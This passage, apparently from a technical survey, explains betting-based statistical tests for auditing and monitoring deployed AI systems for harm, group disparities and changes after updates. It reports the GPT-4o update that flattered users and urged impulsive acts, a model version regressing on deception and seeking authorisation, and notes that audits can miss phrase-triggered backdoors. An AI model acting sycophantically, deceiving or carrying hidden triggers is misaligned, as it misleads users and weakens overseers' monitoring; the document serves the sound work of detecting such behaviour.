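He and Sutherland designed their test for data in which all these relations have to be learned along the way. It combines SKIT's kernels with the subtraction of Shah and Peters. Each round uses a batch of new records, 20 in their experiments:

1. From earlier records, learn to predict the feature lists of A and Y from C. For every record, subtract the predictions from the actual lists, which leaves the residuals.
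2. For two records, multiply the similarity of their A residuals, the similarity of their Y residuals and the similarity of their C values. Call this product s.
3. Average s over all pairs of a new and an earlier record. Divide by the average of s among the earlier records plus a tiny constant ε. This is the raw payoff.
4. Subtract a shift γ from the raw payoff, and replace any result below −1 by −1. This gives the payoff V.
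5. Multiply wealth by 1 + λV, where λ is the betting fraction.

If the predictions are accurate, s averages zero under conditional independence. Because step 2 uses the similarity of C, the test estimates the dependence separately for different kinds of request, so it can detect dependence whose direction changes between them.

The division in step 3 makes the payoff self-normalised. With SKIT, weak dependence gives a small average payoff. Here, if A and Y are conditionally dependent, both averages approach the same number as the data grow, so the raw payoff is close to 1 whether the dependence is strong or weak. The division also allows raw payoffs to fall below −1.

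Capping losses at −1 prevents debt but makes the bet too favourable. For example, a raw payoff of +2 or −2 with equal probability is fair, but the cap changes it to +2 or −1, which averages +0.5. Subtracting a shift of 1 before applying the cap gives +1 or −3, and the cap then turns −3 into −1, so the bet is fair again. The test uses the smallest shift that makes the average payoff zero or less under the null hypothesis.

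This shift depends on the distribution of the raw payoff under the null hypothesis, which is unknown. He and Sutherland treat it as normal with mean zero and estimate its standard deviation from a separate batch of earlier records. For standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, the shift is then about 0.004, 0.10 and 0.62.

The gambler also learns λ and the kernel for C by maximising the log wealth they would have earned on earlier batches. They bet on each batch before using it to estimate the spread and then to learn, so no bet depends on its own outcome.

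#### What is exact and what is approximate

The false alarm rate is guaranteed to stay below α only if the shift is calculated from the true null distribution. For the test that people can actually run, He and Sutherland prove a limit of

α × exp(λ₁U₁ + … + λ_T U_T)

over T rounds. U_t bounds the gambler's unfair advantage in round t. It has one term for the normal approximation, one for the product of the two prediction errors and one for the estimated spread.

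This limit on the false alarm rate has no practical value at their settings. The term for the estimated spread is proportional to 1/(batch size × ε²), and they use ε = 0.000001. With batches of 20 and values of s up to 1, the term exceeds ten billion in every round, while a false alarm rate can't exceed 100%. The formula suggests that larger batches and a larger ε reduce false alarms, and their experiments support this. The evidence that the test keeps false alarms low in practice comes from those experiments, not from the theorem.

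#### Results on synthetic and fairness data

He and Sutherland compared their test with those of Shaer and colleagues and Pandeva and colleagues, and with a classifier-based test. They usually ran each test 100 times. When they supplied the true distribution of A given C, all the tests controlled false alarms on the synthetic data. The tests differed when they had to learn this distribution from 3,000 extra records or from the stream itself. The table shows the results for learning from the stream.

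| Data | He and Sutherland's test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed data, C with 19 coordinates | Few false alarms, power rises quickly | Some have too many false alarms |
| Dependence that changes direction, separate coordinates of C | Reliable power, reasonable false alarm control | Miss the dependence or have far too many false alarms |
| Simulated brain cells of a rat, 100 in each group | High power, few false alarms | Shaer and colleagues' is slower; the other two have too many false alarms |
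| Images of simple shapes | Much better false alarm control than the others | False alarm rates approach 100% |

In the second row, the noise in A and the noise in Y have a correlation of sin(3c), where c depends on C. The correlation is positive for some requests and negative for others, and averages zero, so the generalised covariance measure would miss the dependence.

He and Sutherland used the fairness data, from car insurers in California, Texas, Missouri and Illinois, to test whether premiums depend on living in a mostly minority neighbourhood once the driver's risk is known. To measure false alarms, they shuffled premiums among customers with similar risk. The tests of Pandeva and colleagues and the classifier-based test then raised false alarms nearly every time. Shaer and colleagues' test raised few but had low power. He and Sutherland's test raised few in all four states, and its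 power matched or exceeded that of the others.

These false alarm rates may be lower than an operator with a single chatbot would see, because He and Sutherland took a majority vote among the insurers in each state. If five insurers voted independently and each test had a false alarm rate of 20%, the majority would raise a false alarm only 6% of the time.

Rare harm is a more serious problem. In the running example, 94% of batches of 20 contain no harmful output. If the batch used to estimate the spread contains none, the estimate is close to zero and so is the shift. A harmful output in the next batch can bring a large gain, while the cut limits any loss, so the bet favours the gambler even under conditional independence. The operator would need batches of roughly 3,400 requests to get about ten harmful outputs in each.

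In one experiment, adding 0.1 to the shift reduced false alarms and left power almost unchanged, so some extra caution may not reduce power much. But when the harm label is yes/no and there are only a few request types, pairing records of the same type is simpler and gives an exact guarantee.

### Testing groups against a limit

An operator may care more about whether any group suffers too much harm than about whether harm differs between groups. The null hypothesis is then that a group's harm rate is at most a chosen limit, and the gambler can use the likelihood ratio from the earlier test of 1% against 3%. With a limit of 1% for each language, this test can detect the 2% harm rate of the system that is harmful to everyone. It does not detect the hidden disparity, because both languages have a harm rate of 0.1%.

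For a minority language with a harm rate of 2%, a gambler who bets on 2% against the 1% limit needs roughly 800 requests in that language, or about 8,000 requests in all if the language makes up 10% of traffic. SKIT needs fewer in the running example because the language's harm rate is twenty times that of the other languages but only twice the limit.

The operator still has to decide which groups to test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor, either a person or a program, search for a group on which the system performs badly while the test is running. In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and has the system's output labeled. The auditor can use earlier results to pick each group.

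Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a given share of cases, 5% in their experiments, and in which the system's average score is below a limit q. They test two opposed null hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's search finds a failure mode within m rounds and stays with failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

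Under the model's null hypothesis, every group the auditor can pick has an average score of at least q, so no search strategy has an expected profit, and the auditor can search without correcting for the number of groups. But each case must be drawn at random from the chosen group, because an auditor who picks the worst individual prompts by hand could reject the null hypothesis even if every group of 5% meets the limit.

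#### Four ways to bet against the model

For right-or-wrong scores, the simplest bet is a likelihood ratio. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy is 60%. Each error multiplies wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If accuracy in the chosen groups really is 60%, wealth reaches 20 in fewer than 20 cases on average.

Another version replaces the fixed 60% with an estimate from earlier cases. Two further versions, one with fixed bets and one with estimates, allow for the time the auditor needs to find a bad group. They divide the starting wealth among gamblers who begin at different rounds, so that early losses don't affect the gamblers who start later.

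Before round m, a bad group may still turn up, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have power above α until then. The test therefore starts at round m and bets that the scores are above q. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full α.

#### Experiments and the figure of 20 observations

Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers 448 graduate-level science questions, with a limit of 85% and up to 250 labeled answers. In the version with the largest failure, accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. The adaptive auditor had no access to the subjects or difficulty levels and had to learn from embeddings of the questions. Of the four betting methods, the one that combined estimates with staggered starts detected failures most often.

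They report that a test can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. In this simulation, an auditor who knew from the start which group was failing needed 15 to 25. Reaching a conclusion this quickly also depends on frequent failures. If 2% of outputs are harmful, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 20 contains no harmful outputs.

They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts labeled 81 notes for 28 categories, which gives 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. With a limit of 83%, the combination of estimates and staggered starts again had the most power among the adaptive methods. The auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low accuracy. Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons,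 so a failure mode that covers at least 5% of them has to span more than one category.

#### What a passed audit means

A system can pass an audit more easily when the auditor is weak. In the science simulation, auditors who sampled evenly from all subjects, or who fixed their strategy after 30 practice questions, often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from such an audit that a system is safe for every group. They prove that, as m grows, passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode, but only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists.

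A passed audit shows only that at least one group the auditor examined from round m onwards met the limit. An auditor who examines a bad group without recognising it and moves on to better ones may therefore pass the system. If the auditor also writes the test cases, the result describes those cases rather than real traffic, and a failure mode may be rarer among users than the 5% suggests.

An operator who sets a limit on harm still has to distinguish between kinds of request. In the system with different requests, risky requests make up 5.8% of traffic and have a harm rate of 5%. An auditor who applies a 1% limit to every group that makes up at least 5% of traffic can therefore reject the model's null hypothesis, even though speakers of all languages get equally safe answers to the same requests. Unlike a rejection of independence, this result shows a level of harm that the operator had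 declared unacceptable. If the operator considers 5% tolerable for risky requests, it has to set a separate limit for them before the audit begins.

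## Detecting that outputs became more harmful after a model update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company completed the rollout on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

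Before release, the company's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A monitor that scored outputs by user approval might therefore have shown an improvement.

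OpenAI caught a later regression before release. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy than its predecessor but had regressed on deception and on asking for authorisation, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. A single overall score can hide such a mix of improvements and regressions.

### Change, harm and the link between them

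After an update, an operator may want to know whether anything has changed, whether harm has risen, or whether the link between inputs and harm (the harm rate for each kind of input) has changed. The table shows how the answers can differ in the running example.

| Event | Minority share of requests | Harm rate, minority / others | Overall harm rate | Has harm risen? | Has the link changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
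| None | 10% | 2% / 0.1% | 0.29% | No | No |
| Answers become longer | 10% | 2% / 0.1% | 0.29% | No | No |
| More minority-language users arrive | 50% | 2% / 0.1% | 1.05% | Yes | No |
| An update triples both harm rates | 10% | 6% / 0.3% | 0.87% | Yes | Yes |
| An update evens out the harm | 10% | 0.29% / 0.29% | 0.29% | No | Yes |

SKIT tests whether harm depends on language, which does not directly answer any of these questions. Harm depends on language in every row except the last, including the row where nothing changed.

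### Why a long-running test reacts late

The operator could keep running the earlier test of a 1% harm rate against 3% to find out whether harm has risen. After 1,000 outputs at the old rate, the test's wealth has fallen to 0.0001. If an update then raises the harm rate to 3%, the test takes about 930 more outputs to trigger an alarm, compared with about 230 if it started fresh.

The delay grows with the number of outputs before the update. Log wealth falls by 0.0092 per output at the 1% harm rate before the update and grows by 0.0132 per output at the 3% rate after it, so each output before the update adds 0.7 outputs to the delay. If the update comes after 100,000 outputs, the alarm takes another 70,000, of which 2,100 are harmful. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) derives that, for a general measure of harm, the worst-case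 delay also grows in proportion to the time before the change.

A gambler who adjusts the stake can avoid these losses by not betting while the average harm rate so far is below 1%. But this average reacts slowly. If the harm rate is 0.5% for 100,000 outputs and then jumps to 3%, the gambler won't start betting for another 25,000 outputs, when the average finally passes 1%.

### Restarting at known updates

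An operator who knows when an update happened can reset the wealth to 1 at that moment. The gambler can keep any betting strategy learned from earlier records.

Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With twelve updates a year and an independent 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 46%. To keep it below 5% over all updates, the operator can give the k-th update a level of α/(k(k + 1)), the same division that Podkopaev and colleagues used for repeated looks. The threshold for the twelfth update is then 3,120 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially once harm has risen, this increases the detection time only from about 230 outputs to about 610.

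### Changes that nobody announces

The operator may not know when to restart. A provider can change the model behind an interface without notice, someone can edit the documents a system retrieves, or attackers can start sharing a new prompt. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) deals with this by starting a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every output. The gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover.

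The operator can add up the wealths of all these gamblers or track only the largest. In the example, neither requires storing more than one number, M, which starts at 0:

- **Sum:** M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1)
- **Maximum:** M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1)

Here L_n is the multiplier from the latest output, which is 3 if the output was harmful and about 0.98 otherwise. Statisticians have used both rules with likelihood ratios since the 1950s and 1960s. The sum is called Shiryaev–Roberts and the maximum is called CUSUM. Shin and colleagues extended them to e-processes in general, so the operator does not need to know the exact distributions before and after the change, and the records need not be independent.

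An e-detector is a nonnegative process for which, if nothing has changed, the expected value whenever the operator stops is at most the expected number of outputs seen by then. The sum has this property because each output adds one gambler, whose expected wealth is at most 1. If the operator raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold c, then M is at least c at that moment, so the average number of outputs before a false alarm (the average run length) must also be at least c. The bound also holds for the maximum, which is never larger than the sum.

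With a threshold of 10,000, the sum detects a jump in the harm rate from 1% to 3% after roughly 350 outputs, however long the system ran beforehand. If the harm rate stays at 1%, the average run length is between 10,000 and 30,000 outputs. At the same threshold, the maximum takes roughly 670 outputs to detect the jump, but its average run length is over a million. An operator who is sure that the old harm rate was 1% could lower the threshold for the maximum to about 100, and the two rules would then perform about equally.

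Shin and colleagues demonstrated an e-detector on eight seasons of scoring margins from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. It was designed to detect a rise in the average margin from at most −1 point to above 1 point. The only assumption about individual games was that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

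### A lifetime limit or an average time between false alarms

If the lifetime false alarm rate is 5%, at least 95% of monitors on systems that never change will never raise an alarm. With an average run length of 10,000, however, a monitor on such a system could still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, note that the probability of a false alarm within the first m outputs is at most m/c, where c is the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, this probability is at most 5% for the first 500 outputs.

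An operator can combine restarts with a lifetime guarantee by dividing a total starting wealth of 1 among the gamblers. Saha and Ramdas suggest giving the gambler who starts at output s a share proportional to 1/(s × (1 + ln s)²), because these shares have a finite sum. Later gamblers start with less wealth, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table gives rough averages for the jump from 1% to 3%.

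| Monitoring method | False alarm guarantee | Delay if the jump comes after 1,000 outputs | Delay if it comes after 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler from the beginning | 5% over the lifetime | 930 | 70,000 |
| Restart at a known update | 5% for each update | 230 | 230 |
| Many gamblers sharing a wealth of 1 | 5% over the lifetime | Up to 1,100 | Up to 1,500 |
| Sum of gamblers with a wealth of 1 each | Average run length of at least 10,000 | 350 | 350 |

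The last method would also raise an average of three to ten false alarms in 100,000 outputs without a change. Raising the threshold to a million makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and adds only about 350 outputs to the delay. A guarantee on the average run length suits an operator if a false alarm takes up an hour of an engineer's time. If an alarm automatically withdraws the model, the lifetime limit may be worth the longer delay.

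### Which changes can be detected

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) determines exactly which changes can be detected when records are i.i.d. before the change and i.i.d. with a different distribution after it. The operator first specifies which distributions are acceptable and which are harmful. The detector must satisfy the m/c limit on early false alarms, have an average run length of at least c, and have a delay that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of c.

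Such a detector exists if and only if there is a list of events, each concerning a fixed number of records, such that every harmful distribution makes at least one event on the list more likely than any acceptable distribution does. The list may be infinite if its entries can be numbered.

If the acceptable systems are those with a harm rate of at most 1%, the event that the next output is harmful is enough to distinguish them from harmful systems, because its probability is above 1% for every harmful system and at most 1% for every acceptable one. Any rise above 1% is detectable, but a small rise can take very long to detect. Ramdas's results imply that, for a large threshold c, the shortest possible delay is about ln c divided by the best achievable growth rate of log wealth. For a rise to 3%, that rate is 0.0132, so each tenfold increase in c adds about 175 outputs to the delay. A rise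 to 1.1% takes roughly 270 times as long to detect as a rise to 3%.

The condition fails if the operator accepts any harm rate as long as it stays constant. A system that jumped to 3% at its first output then can't be distinguished from an acceptable system that was always at 3%. Operators face this problem when they don't know the old harm rate. Saha and Ramdas show that a change is still detectable if enough records precede it. Their method runs a separate set of gamblers against every possible constant distribution and raises the alarm when the smallest total reaches the threshold.

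Ramdas also shows that a guarantee on the average run length alone is too weak for this result. For example, a rule could flip a coin and raise an alarm at the first output on heads, or after 20,000 outputs on tails. Its average run length is about 10,000, but half of all operators get a false alarm at the first output. The m/c limit excludes this rule because it allows at most a 0.01% probability of a false alarm at the first output.

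### Tracking harm against a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas argued in 2021 that a monitor should ignore changes that do no harm. Earlier betting tests by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues raised an alarm whenever the data stopped being i.i.d., even if the model worked as well as before. The proposed alternative compares the model's risk, meaning its average loss, before and after deployment. The loss can be any bounded score, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. The method has three steps:

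1. From a labeled sample collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound on the old risk.
2. After each new labeled record, update a lower confidence bound on the new risk that is valid at all times together.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound on the new risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

Each bound uses half of α, so the lifetime false alarm rate is at most α. In one experiment, a neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones, and the test tolerated an increase of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only moving the digits and otherwise changing their geometry consistently triggered the alarm, even though this distortion is arguably the least harmful to a human reader. The operator therefore has to measure how a change affects the model's outputs, because its appearance can be misleading.

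The size of the old sample matters a lot when harm is rare. If 1,000 records from before the update contain three harmful outputs, the 97.5% upper bound on the old harm rate is about 0.9%. Even with zero tolerance, the test could then miss a tripling of the harm rate from 0.29% to 0.87%, however long monitoring lasts.

If the records are independent, the method allows the new distribution to drift, but it then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which reacts late for the same reason as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention Gary Lorden's 1971 remedy, which starts a new test at every record and guarantees an average of at least 1/α records before a false alarm. At α = 5%, the guarantee is only 20 records, so the operator needs a much smaller α.

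Timans and colleagues track the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that, at every moment, the expected loss given the past is at most a fixed limit ε. Each new loss z multiplies wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is between 0 and 1/ε. With ε = 1% and λ = 2.02, this is exactly the test of 1% against 3%. They set λ from the average and the spread of past losses, so it rises when the average is well above ε and falls to zero when the average is below it. The test needs no labeled sample from before the update, and the records may depend on each other in any way.

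To make the test react faster, Timans and colleagues use a sliding window that keeps only the latest records. In one experiment, they monitored a model that predicts wear in a ship's turbine. The turbine was healthy at first and then slowly degraded. The average delay was 1,416 records without a window and 394 with a window of 50. They compared the test with a method that raises an alarm when the average loss in the window passes the limit. That method had a delay of 146 records but raised false alarms, while the betting test raised none in 50 runs.

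The lifetime guarantee on false alarms still holds if the operator uses a window of recent rounds only to choose the stake. It fails if the operator also drops old rounds from the wealth and keeps the same threshold, because each new window gives the wealth another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

Labeling several records at each step also shortens the delay, which helps if the operator wants to save time, but it requires more labels. In an image experiment with a window of 50, labeling 50 records per step instead of one cut the delay from 349 steps to 131 and raised the number of labels used from about 350 to over 6,000.

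### Asking both models the same questions

An operator who still has access to the old model can test an update without waiting for user traffic. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each test prompt to the old and the new model and score both answers between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Wealth is then multiplied by

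[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / exp(ε).

The tolerance ε is the largest allowed distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest average value of φ(old score) − φ(new score) over all networks φ of the chosen type. If it is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, and saved ten versions of each. With zero tolerance and α = 5%, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. Versions further from the original needed fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

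Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as describing computer code and rewriting questions. Toxicity rose in all five cases. One of these models was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less, so an operator can't rely on the purpose of an update to judge its risk. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run.

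The test detects improvements as well as deterioration. In another experiment comparing Llama 3 with a better translation model, it raised the alarm in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. An operator who only wants to know whether harm has risen can use a simpler bet on the difference between the new and old harm labels. The gambler wins when only the new answer is harmful, loses when only the old one is, and breaks even otherwise. If the harm rate rises from 1% to 3% and the two answers are independent, this bet takes about 600 prompts to detect the rise. The fresh 1% test takes only 230 outputs, but it requires the operator to know the old harm rate.

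Both versions of the audit depend on the choice of prompts. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. The audit also cannot detect a rise in harm caused by changes in what users ask for, because its prompts stay the same.

### Adapting to mild changes in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when adaptation fails. It builds on conformal test martingales, in which a gambler bets on how unusual each new record is. A model predicts Y from X, and the size of its error is the record's strangeness score. The conformal p-value is the share of scores, including the new one, that are higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the records are exchangeable, these p-values are independent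 and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler profits if they start to cluster.

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm just because the mix of users has changed. WATCH prevents this by giving more weight to earlier records whose inputs have become more common. When the minority language's share rises from 10% to 50%, each earlier record in that language gets a weight of 50/10 = 5, and each of the other earlier records gets 50/90 = 0.56. Harmful outputs then make up 1.05% of the total weight, which matches their new share of the traffic, so the p-values are uniform again. In practice, WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

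A second martingale monitors only the inputs. It decides when the weighting begins and helps to explain an alarm:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from the earlier ones to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the link between X and Y |

The diagnosis can be wrong if the model and its users change at the same time. For example, if a company releases a new model and opens a new market on the same day, both monitors may raise an alarm, and the operator may blame the users for a fault in the model.

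On three data sets, Prinster and colleagues compared how long WATCH and Podkopaev and Ramdas's betting method took to detect a change in the link between X and Y. The lifetime false alarm rate was 1% for the first pair of columns, and the average run length was 20,000 for the second pair.

| Data | WATCH, lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime limit | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
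|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times faster under the lifetime limit, but restarting the older method removed most of the difference. This suggests that the older method was slow mainly because it reacts late, as any long-running average does. WATCH still has the advantage in computing time, which grows linearly with the length of the log, compared with quadratically for the older method with restarts.

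WATCH's false alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so a poor estimate can also cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues corrected the underlying theorem in a later version of the paper, after finding a counterexample with three observations. The general theorem now requires that, once the earlier records are known, their order does not help predict the next one. This condition holds for the i.i.d. data in their main setting, but not in a chat log where users rephrase a request that the model has just refused.

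Rare harm is another obstacle, because WATCH's bets multiply wealth by at most 1.5 per record, however unusual the record is. Suppose an update triples the harm rates in the running example, and the strangeness score is the yes/no harm label. A gambler who always bet on low p-values would lose about 4% of their wealth per output on average, because random variation among the harmless outputs would reduce wealth more than the few harmful outputs would increase it. The operator would need graded harm scores or a bet that multiplies wealth by much more when p-values are very low. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables and images, and list language models and AI agents as future work.

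### Choosing a method

The methods require different data and answer different questions.

| Method | What an alarm means | Labels needed | Reference data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average harm has risen by more than the tolerance | A harm score for each monitored output | A labeled sample from before the update | Independent records, bounded scores |
| Timans and colleagues | Expected harm has exceeded a fixed limit at some point | A harm score for each monitored output | None | Bounded scores |
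| Richter and colleagues | The scores have changed by more than the tolerance, for better or worse | A score for both models' answers | The old model or its saved answers | Independent test prompts, bounded scores |
| WATCH | The link has changed, or the weights do not fit the new inputs | Y for each monitored record | A labeled sample from before the change | I.i.d. records before and after the change in inputs, correct weights |

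If many new minority-language users arrive and the overall harm rate rises from 0.29% to 1.05%, a risk tracker with a limit of 0.5% will eventually raise an alarm. WATCH is designed to adapt to this shift in users without raising an alarm, because the model responds to each request as before. The operator has to decide whether the shift is harmless. Total harm to users has increased, but rolling back the model would not reduce it.

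For a planned update, the audit with paired prompts is the natural first step, since it can run before any user sees the new model. A risk tracker that restarts at the release can then monitor real traffic, and an e-detector can detect unannounced changes. ChatGPT had more than enough traffic to detect a change within hours, but none of these methods would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy without a score for it, and the launch process did not include one.

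### Finding the inputs behind an increase

A risk tracker shows that harm has risen but not for whom. SKIT can help identify them, but running it on the new model's harm scores would not be enough, because harm already depended on language before the update.

The operator can instead apply SKIT to the change in harm. For each test prompt, let X be the prompt or its language, and let Y be the new model's harm label minus the old model's. Y is +1 if only the new answer is harmful, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of Y is the same for every value of X.

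Suppose an update raises the harm rate in the minority language from 2% to 6% and leaves it at 0.1% elsewhere. In 10,000 test prompts, harmful outputs rise from 29 to 69. If the two models' answers to a prompt are independent, about 59 minority-language prompts get a value of +1 and 19 get −1. Among the other prompts, about nine get each value. SKIT's witness function learns to assign high values to the combination of the minority language and a rise in harm. With prompt embeddings as X, the function could identify a topic that nobody had thought to check.

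The test can raise an alarm even when an update multiplies every group's harm rate by the same factor. For example, tripling every rate adds four percentage points in the minority language and 0.2 elsewhere, so the change depends on language. If the harm rate instead rises by two percentage points in both groups, the average change does not depend on language, and a risk tracker is the better tool.

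The operator can use the witness function to find topics where harm may have increased, but should then estimate the increase by sending both models a fresh set of prompts from the suspected topic. The original prompts will tend to overstate the increase because they were singled out for their high harm rate.

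## Harm scores, results on language models and several monitors at once

If the harm score is wrong more often for some inputs than for others, a test can detect dependence when true harm does not depend on the inputs, or miss it when true harm does.

### When a classifier's errors depend on language

Suppose a classifier labels each output harmful or harmless. For a given language, let h be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches, and w the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of outputs it flags is

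h × s + (1 − h) × w.

If s and w are the same in every language, the flagged rates of two languages differ by (s − w) times the difference in their true harm rates, so the errors weaken a real dependence but cannot create one. If the error rates vary with language, they can also create a dependence where none exists. The table shows both effects for variations on the running example. Its last column assumes the ideal witness and a stake of one half.

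| Classifier | True harm rate, minority / others | Flagged rate, minority / others | Rounds to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 2% / 0.1% | 2% / 0.1% | 2,240 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs in every language | 2% / 0.1% | 3.0% / 1.1% | 3,650 |
| Wrongly flags 1.9% of harmless outputs in the minority language only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.0% / 0.1% | 2,240 |
| Misses 95% of harmful outputs in the minority language only | 2% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Never |

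In the third row, true harm is independent of language, but SKIT raises the alarm as quickly as in the running example. Lowering α would only delay this alarm, because the score does depend on language. In the fourth row, the minority language is twenty times as risky, but SKIT cannot detect this because the score is independent of language.

Real classifiers make both kinds of error. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. They used harmless messages that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and hateful messages without slurs or swear words. The table gives their results for two guard models (language models trained to recognise unsafe text).

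| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

These rates are much higher than an operator should expect in ordinary traffic, because the messages were chosen to be difficult. The differences between languages could still slow detection. If Qwen3Guard's Hindi miss rate applied to the minority language in the running example and its English miss rate applied to the other languages, the flagged rates would be 0.46% and 0.09%, respectively. The ideal gambler would then need about 13,600 rounds instead of 2,240.

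Qwen3Guard flags the fewest harmless messages in Hindi but also misses the most hate in that language, so an operator who checks only for wrongful flags could conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. The 8B version separated hate from harmless messages much better than a 0.6B version in nine languages, but both were near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

Some classifiers react to the script a text is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that non-Latin script alone used to raise the unsafe score of its multilingual guard model. The training data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, and wrongly flagging safe text remained the model's main error across languages.

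The operator also has to know what kind of harm the score measures. In the log described in *WildChat* (2024), sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's Moderation classifier marked as toxic, so a test that used this label would mostly detect which users write about sex.

Measuring a classifier's error rate in each language takes many labeled examples. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with an identical error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Detecting one language whose true error rate is ten points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

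### Human checks on part of the log

Removing wrongful flags takes little work when harm is rare. In the third row of the first table, 10,000 requests produce about 29 flags, 20 of them in the minority language. If people review all 29, they confirm one harmful output in the minority language and nine in the others, as expected if harm is independent of language. The operator can then run SKIT on the confirmed flags.

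Missed harm takes more work to find. In the fourth row, the classifier misses 19 harmful outputs among 1,000 minority-language requests. If people also review a random tenth of the unflagged outputs, they read about 1,000 outputs and find about two of the 19.

The operator can weight these few discoveries to account for the harmful outputs nobody found. A confirmed flag scores 1, a harmful output found in the random tenth scores 10, and everything else scores 0. An unflagged harmful output has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 10, so its average score is 1, the same as a confirmed flag's. The average score in each language therefore equals the true harm rate, provided the reviewers are right.

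SKIT needs two changes to use these scores. The first is a linear kernel for Y, because two languages can have the same average score but a different mix of ones and tens, and a characteristic kernel would detect that difference. The second is to divide every payoff by 10 to keep losses within the stake, so a confirmed flag earns only a tenth as much as before.

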